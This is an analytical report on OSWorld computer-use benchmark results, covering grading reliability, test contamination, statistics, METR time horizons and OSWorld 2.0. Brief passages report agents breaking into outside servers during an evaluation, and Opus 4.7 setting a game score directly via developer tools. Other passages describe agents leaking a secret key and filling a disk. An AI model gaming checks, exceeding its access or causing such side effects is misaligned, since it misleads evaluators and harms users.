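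Grading by subgoal also reveals wasted effort. Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its task, which would not lower its OSWorld score if the final file was correct. But the judge model makes mistakes too. It agreed with the human annotators on 94.1% of subgoals, and a typical task has nine subgoals, so even a few errors can change the verdict on the whole task. The two-point gap between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

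### Training on the test

OSWorld's tasks, checkers and reference files are public, and its virtual machines are connected to the internet. An agent could in principle download the finished file instead of making it, without breaking into any server. Epoch AI knew of no agent that had done so. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into outside servers during an evaluation, as a sign of how far strong agents may go for a good score.

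Developers can also train a model on the public tasks. The best-known suspicion of this concerns OSAgent, for which TheAGI (also called AGI, Inc.) reported a score of 76.26%. The score appeared on the verified leaderboard in October 2025 under the name AGI-0, more than six points above the next-best system.

AGI, Inc.'s *The World's Most Capable Computer Agent* (2025) describes training on "hundreds of thousands of synthetic and OSWorld tasks", with checkers supplying the reward. "OSWorld tasks" could mean the benchmark's own tasks or new ones in the same environment. The announcement does not mention any tasks held out from training.

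The entry later disappeared from the leaderboard, but AGI, Inc. still publishes the score. The removal does not prove that the score was inflated. However, no verified result matched it until April 2026, so an accurate score would have put the company about six months ahead of everyone else.

Training on the test raises scores, though it is hard to say by how much. In the *ComputerSD* experiment, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a small model's score by 7.7 points on the categories it was trained on but did not raise it on the rest. A developer who trained a large model on all the categories could gain more or less than that.

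### Chance

An agent's score depends partly on which tasks happen to be in the benchmark. If the 361 tasks are a random sample of similar ones, the usual formula for the sampling error of a success rate *p*, written as a fraction, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / 361)

The standard error is 2.6 percentage points for a score of 60% and 1.6 for a score of 90%. Opinion polls report a margin of error about twice as large, which would be roughly three points either way for a score of 90%.

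The two leading results in August 2026 were 90.2% for Intelligence-Indeed Agent and 86.0% for Claude Fable 5, each from a single run. The gap is 4.2 points, or about 15 tasks. The scores have standard errors of 1.6 and 1.8 points, so the standard error of the gap is √(1.6² + 1.8²), or about 2.4 points. The 95% range for the true difference runs from about −0.5 to 9 points. Intelligence-Indeed Agent is probably better, but the gap could be due to chance.

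A task-by-task comparison could show whether one agent's 15-task lead over another is statistically significant. Both agents attempted the same tasks, so only the tasks on which their results differed help show which is better. If there were fewer than about 60 of these, the lead would be significant. The number could well be that low, since both agents tend to fail broken tasks.

Scores vary less when a test is repeated on the same tasks, because only the agent's behaviour changes. In Yutori's copy of the table, the standard deviation is 1.5 points across ten single-attempt runs of Agent S3 with GPT-5 and 2.2 points across two runs of Holo3. According to Steel.dev, Anthropic's own five runs of Claude Fable 5 averaged 85.0%, a point below the verified run.

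Chance can move a score either way, but it tends to inflate record scores. With dozens of agents on the leaderboard, most of them tested once, the one in first place is more likely than the others to have had a lucky run. If the record holder were tested again, it would probably score a little lower.

### Passing the human baseline

The human score of 72.36% also has a sampling error, of about 2.3 points, so Agent S3's lead of 0.24 points in December 2025 was no evidence that it was better than the human testers. The later lead of almost 18 points is far too large to be due to chance.

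The human baseline comes from students who worked on the original tasks, before XLANG Lab repaired their faults. The lab kept using that score as the comparison after the revision, so it compares people and agents on slightly different tests. If the repairs had helped people as much as they seem to have helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the baseline would be about 80%. Holo3 became the first verified system to pass that level in April 2026.

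The testers were also new to the software. Claude Sonnet 4.6's verified score of 72.1% practically equals the human baseline, but Anthropic wrote at its release that it "certainly still lags behind the most skilled humans at using computers". A score of 90% is good evidence that an agent can complete more short desktop tasks than capable newcomers can. It is weaker evidence that the agent can outperform office workers, who know their own programs and can ask a colleague what an unclear instruction means.

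## How the trend compares with longer tasks, other benchmarks and forecasts

A 90% score on OSWorld is hard to compare with a 90% score on a mathematics contest because the tasks have so little in common. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, compares such results using the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI completes half the time. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* put nine benchmarks, including OSWorld, on this scale.

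### Time horizons for nine benchmarks

METR's method assumes that AI models fail more often on tasks that take people longer. The formula is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h / t)))

where *p* is a model's chance of completing a task, *t* is the time a person needs for it, and *h* is the model's horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. With a slope of 0.6, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, so a model with a one-hour horizon would complete 65% of half-hour tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

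METR knows which of its own software tasks each model passed, so it can work out both the horizon and the slope for those tasks. For OSWorld it had only overall scores, and a single score can't determine both. It therefore assumed a slope of 0.6, roughly the average on its software tasks, and looked for the horizon at which the formula would predict the actual score, given OSWorld's mix of task lengths. METR took the lengths from the human timings of Xie and colleagues and divided them by the human success rate of 0.7236, because completion time understates the difficulty of tasks that people often fail.

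Models had time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics contests and science questions, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. Horizons on OSWorld and WebArena were 40 to 100 times shorter. The gap was about 50-fold in March 2025, which puts the computer-use horizon at around two minutes. Computer use was improving at a similar rate but was about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months.

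Inaccurate clicking might help explain why computer use was so far behind, but METR doubts that it is the only cause, because agents did just as badly on WebArena, where they could read the web page's underlying structure.

METR calls its OSWorld estimate highly uncertain because it had no results for individual tasks and the leaderboard mixes very different agent frameworks. When METR tried the same shortcut on its software tasks, the horizons were usually within 25% of the properly calculated ones and always within a factor of two. The shortcut did worse on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems whose true slope is much steeper than 0.6, and made progress there look too fast. METR also expects real work to be harder than benchmark tasks, which are cheap to run and grade and therefore easy to train on.

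### What the later OSWorld scores imply

A simplified calculation, not METR's own, extends the comparison to 2026. Suppose every OSWorld task takes a person 155 seconds, which is the median of 112 seconds divided by 0.7236. Rearranging METR's formula gives

h = 155 seconds × 2^(log-odds / β)

The table applies this to three record scores, with METR's slope of 0.6 and two alternatives.

| Date | Top score | Horizon, slope 0.3 | Horizon, slope 0.6 | Horizon, slope 1.0 |
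| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | 12.24% | 2 seconds | 16 seconds | 40 seconds |
| August 2025 | 60.8% | 7 minutes | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| July 2026 | 90.2% | 7 hours | 34 minutes | 12 minutes |

With a slope of 0.6, the horizon doubled about every four months, both before and after August 2025. This steady doubling isn't separate evidence of steady progress, because the horizon is just the log-odds in different units if all tasks have the same length.

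The 34-minute figure is much less reliable than the four-minute one. When an agent passes about 60% of tasks, its horizon is close to the length of those tasks, so the slope hardly matters. At 90%, the horizon is longer than almost any task in the benchmark, so the estimate depends on an assumption about how the agent would do on longer tasks it never attempted. Changing the slope from 1.0 to 0.3 then raises the estimate from 12 minutes to seven hours.

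Faulty tasks can also lower the horizon estimate. If 5% of OSWorld tasks were impossible to pass, the leading agent would have passed about 95% of the others, and its horizon would be 76 minutes instead of 34.

METR's software measurements have reached a similar limit. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Software horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2024. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5, from August 2025, a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, about 30 times the OSWorld figure for that month.

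These horizons describe how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks at its horizon, rather than being 50% on each one. On software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab built *OSWorld 2.0*, a set of 108 tasks, to test agents on longer work. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, and Claude Opus 4.7 used an average of 318 tool calls per task.

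In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It reads the company's guidelines, finds receipts in an e-mail account, matches them to bank charges, and looks up the employee's details in an old report. Partway through, a new e-mail changes what the claim should contain. The agent should also ask the user, played by a language model, about an inconsistency in the records.

The benchmark runs its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat. This avoids the problems live websites caused in the original OSWorld and lets the maintainers change a task while the agent is working on it.

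Tasks have an average of 27 checkpoints each, which the checker inspects at the end. Epoch AI explains two ways to turn these into a score. Full completion is the percentage of tasks on which every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints passed per task. The two can differ widely: an agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints would average a partial score of 95% but fully complete only about a quarter of its tasks.

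In June 2026, the best agent on OSWorld 2.0 was Claude Opus 4.8, which fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. The same model scored about 83% on OSWorld-Verified. On OSWorld 2.0 it cost about $72 per task, compared with $25.50 for GPT-5.5, which completed 13.0%. GPT-5.5 did no better with 500 steps than with 150, while Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, rose from 4.6% to 13.9%.

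Later announcements often lead with the partial score. Simular's *Sai tops OSWorld 2.1, beating GPT and Opus with lower costs* (2026) reports a "success rate" of 73% for its agent Sai, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.57%. Both figures are partial scores, and Sai completed only 28.25% of the tasks in full, compared with 23.14% for Sol.

| System | Version of the test | Full completion | Partial score |
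| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June release | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, as listed by Simular | OSWorld 2.0 | 23.1% | 62.6% |
| Sai | OSWorld 2.0 | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower entry | Not stated | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher entry | Probably OSWorld 2.1 | 44.3% | 77.7% |
| Sai, October update | OSWorld 2.1 | 41.7% | 77.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | August release, modified by Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |
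| GPT-6 Astra | August release, offline tasks only | – | 72.6% |

The two entries for Claude Opus 5 come from the *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard of Snorkel AI, a data company that helped develop the benchmark. Both are for maximum effort, and the leaderboard gives no reason for the 13-point difference between them. Simular compares the higher entry with its own result on OSWorld 2.1, a later release, so the higher entry probably comes from that release too. The lower entry is the more cautious one to compare with June's 20.6%.

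Releases differ in grading as well as tasks. In a task that involves playing Chrome's dinosaur game, Opus 4.7 opened the browser's developer tools and set the score to 150 directly. According to Simular, the older checker passed this, while the current one gives zero to any run that uses those tools.

The newest results are even harder to compare. Steel.dev notes that Anthropic changed both tasks and grading for Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports partial scores on the tasks that work without internet access: 72.6% for Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's simulation of running times, Astra needed about 40 minutes per task and Sol about 75. The full-completion rate has clearly risen since June, but the best figure ranges from about 31% to 44% depending on which results count as comparable.

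### Whether length explains the drop

METR's formula predicts most of the fall from 83% to 21%. The next table shows the simplified calculation for four models on both benchmarks, treating every OSWorld 2.0 task as taking 96 minutes. It uses full-completion scores and the lower entry for Opus 5.

| Model | OSWorld-Verified | Implied horizon | OSWorld 2.0 | Implied horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
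| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% | 8 minutes | 8.3% | 6 minutes |
| MiniMax M3 | 75.2% | 9 minutes | 4.6% | 3 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 83.4% | 17 minutes | 20.6% | 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% | 17 minutes | 31.4% | 39 minutes |

For Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, the two benchmarks give nearly the same horizon, even though the tasks in one are almost 40 times as long as those in the other. Some of that agreement may be luck, because the human times come from newcomers for one benchmark and skilled users for the other, and the slope is still an assumption.

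The benchmarks disagree on the other two models. MiniMax M3's horizon is a third as long on OSWorld 2.0, in line with its steep drop on OSWorld-Pro. Claude Opus 5 has the same OSWorld-Verified score as Opus 4.8 but about twice its horizon on the longer tasks. OSWorld-Verified had apparently become too easy to show a difference between them.

AI agents' progress on computer use does not seem to have caught up with their progress on software tasks. If the best time horizon on software tasks was at least 16 hours in spring 2026, it was at least 48 times Opus 4.8's 20-minute horizon on computer use. METR found a gap of about the same size in March 2025.

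Results by task length also broadly support the formula. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed between 20% and 24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model fully completed more than 10% of tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed a longer task. But 20% to 24% is a little low for models that score around 80% on OSWorld-Verified, and *OSWorld 2.0* reports that agents often fail tasks people find easy, so something besides length is making these tasks hard.

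### Where agents fail on long tasks

Agents in the original OSWorld study often identified the right action but clicked in the wrong place. In *OSWorld 2.0*, they usually manage the individual actions but lose track of the task as a whole. They forget a condition in the instructions, overlook a message that arrives mid-task, guess instead of asking the user, or finish without checking the result.

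The agents did worst when they had to find or keep track of information that was not in the instructions, such as details buried in old records, long lists of items whose status changes, and documents that contradict each other.

Simular describes a vaccination task that shows how small such a mistake can be. The third dose of hepatitis B vaccine must come at least 16 weeks after the first and eight weeks after the second. The patient's third dose came 110 days after the first, two days too early, and only 40 days after the second, so the patient needed a fourth appointment. Opus 4.7 counted three doses, marked the vaccine as complete, and scored 0.4. GPT-5.6 Sol typed "Jennifer" for a patient named Jeniffer and scored zero. Simular chose this example to advertise Sai, which got full marks, so it is weak evidence of how often each model makes such errors.

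Agents also spend little effort correcting themselves, with error recovery and repairs to earlier work taking up less than 7% of every model's activity. If an agent doesn't go back and fix a wrong figure in an expense claim, the error will carry through to the final form, and one failed checkpoint is enough to lose full completion.

GPT-5.5 did 78% of its work through code, files and direct calls to software, while Opus 4.7 split its work about equally between those methods and the graphical interface. GPT-5.5 scored zero on fewer tasks than Opus 4.7 (19% compared with 31%), but Opus 4.7 completed more tasks in full. MiniMax M3, which kept switching between the two approaches, scored zero on 45%. These results come from one run per model, and weaker models may switch more because they are stuck.

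Some agents caused damage while making progress. One uploaded a project to GitLab, a site for storing code, without noticing that it contained a secret access key. Another saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes free, downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, and filled the disk. Checks for such side effects are separate from the completion score, so a task can count as complete even if the user would be unhappy with the result.

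### What forecasters expected

In AI Digest's survey by Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 421 people forecast AI progress in 2025. They knew that the top OSWorld score was 24.5%, and their median forecast for the end of the year was 60%. The actual top score was 72.6%, nearly 13 points higher.

About half of that error comes from Agent S3's use of ten attempts per task. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 66% with a single attempt, six points above the median forecast. A forecaster in early 2025 could reasonably have assumed a single attempt.

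*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted that agents would reach 65% on the same benchmark in mid-2025 and 80% around the turn of the year. The verified record passed 65% by October 2025 and 80% in April 2026, so both milestones came three or four months late. Going from 65% to 80% took about six months, which is roughly what the scenario predicted.

At the end of 2025, the record was 72.6%, closer to the scenario's forecast of 80% than to the survey's forecast of 60%. If only single-attempt results are counted, the survey's forecast was closer.

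In its July 2025 study, METR forecast that even fields with horizons of seconds or minutes might reach days or weeks within five years. A two-minute horizon in March 2025 would grow to about 13 hours by March 2030 if it doubled every seven months, or to about 1,100 hours (27 working weeks) if it doubled every four months. Claude Opus 5's lower OSWorld 2.0 score implies a horizon of 39 minutes, about 17 months after the two-minute starting point. That is one doubling about every four months, which matches the faster path, though the two-minute starting point is a rough estimate.
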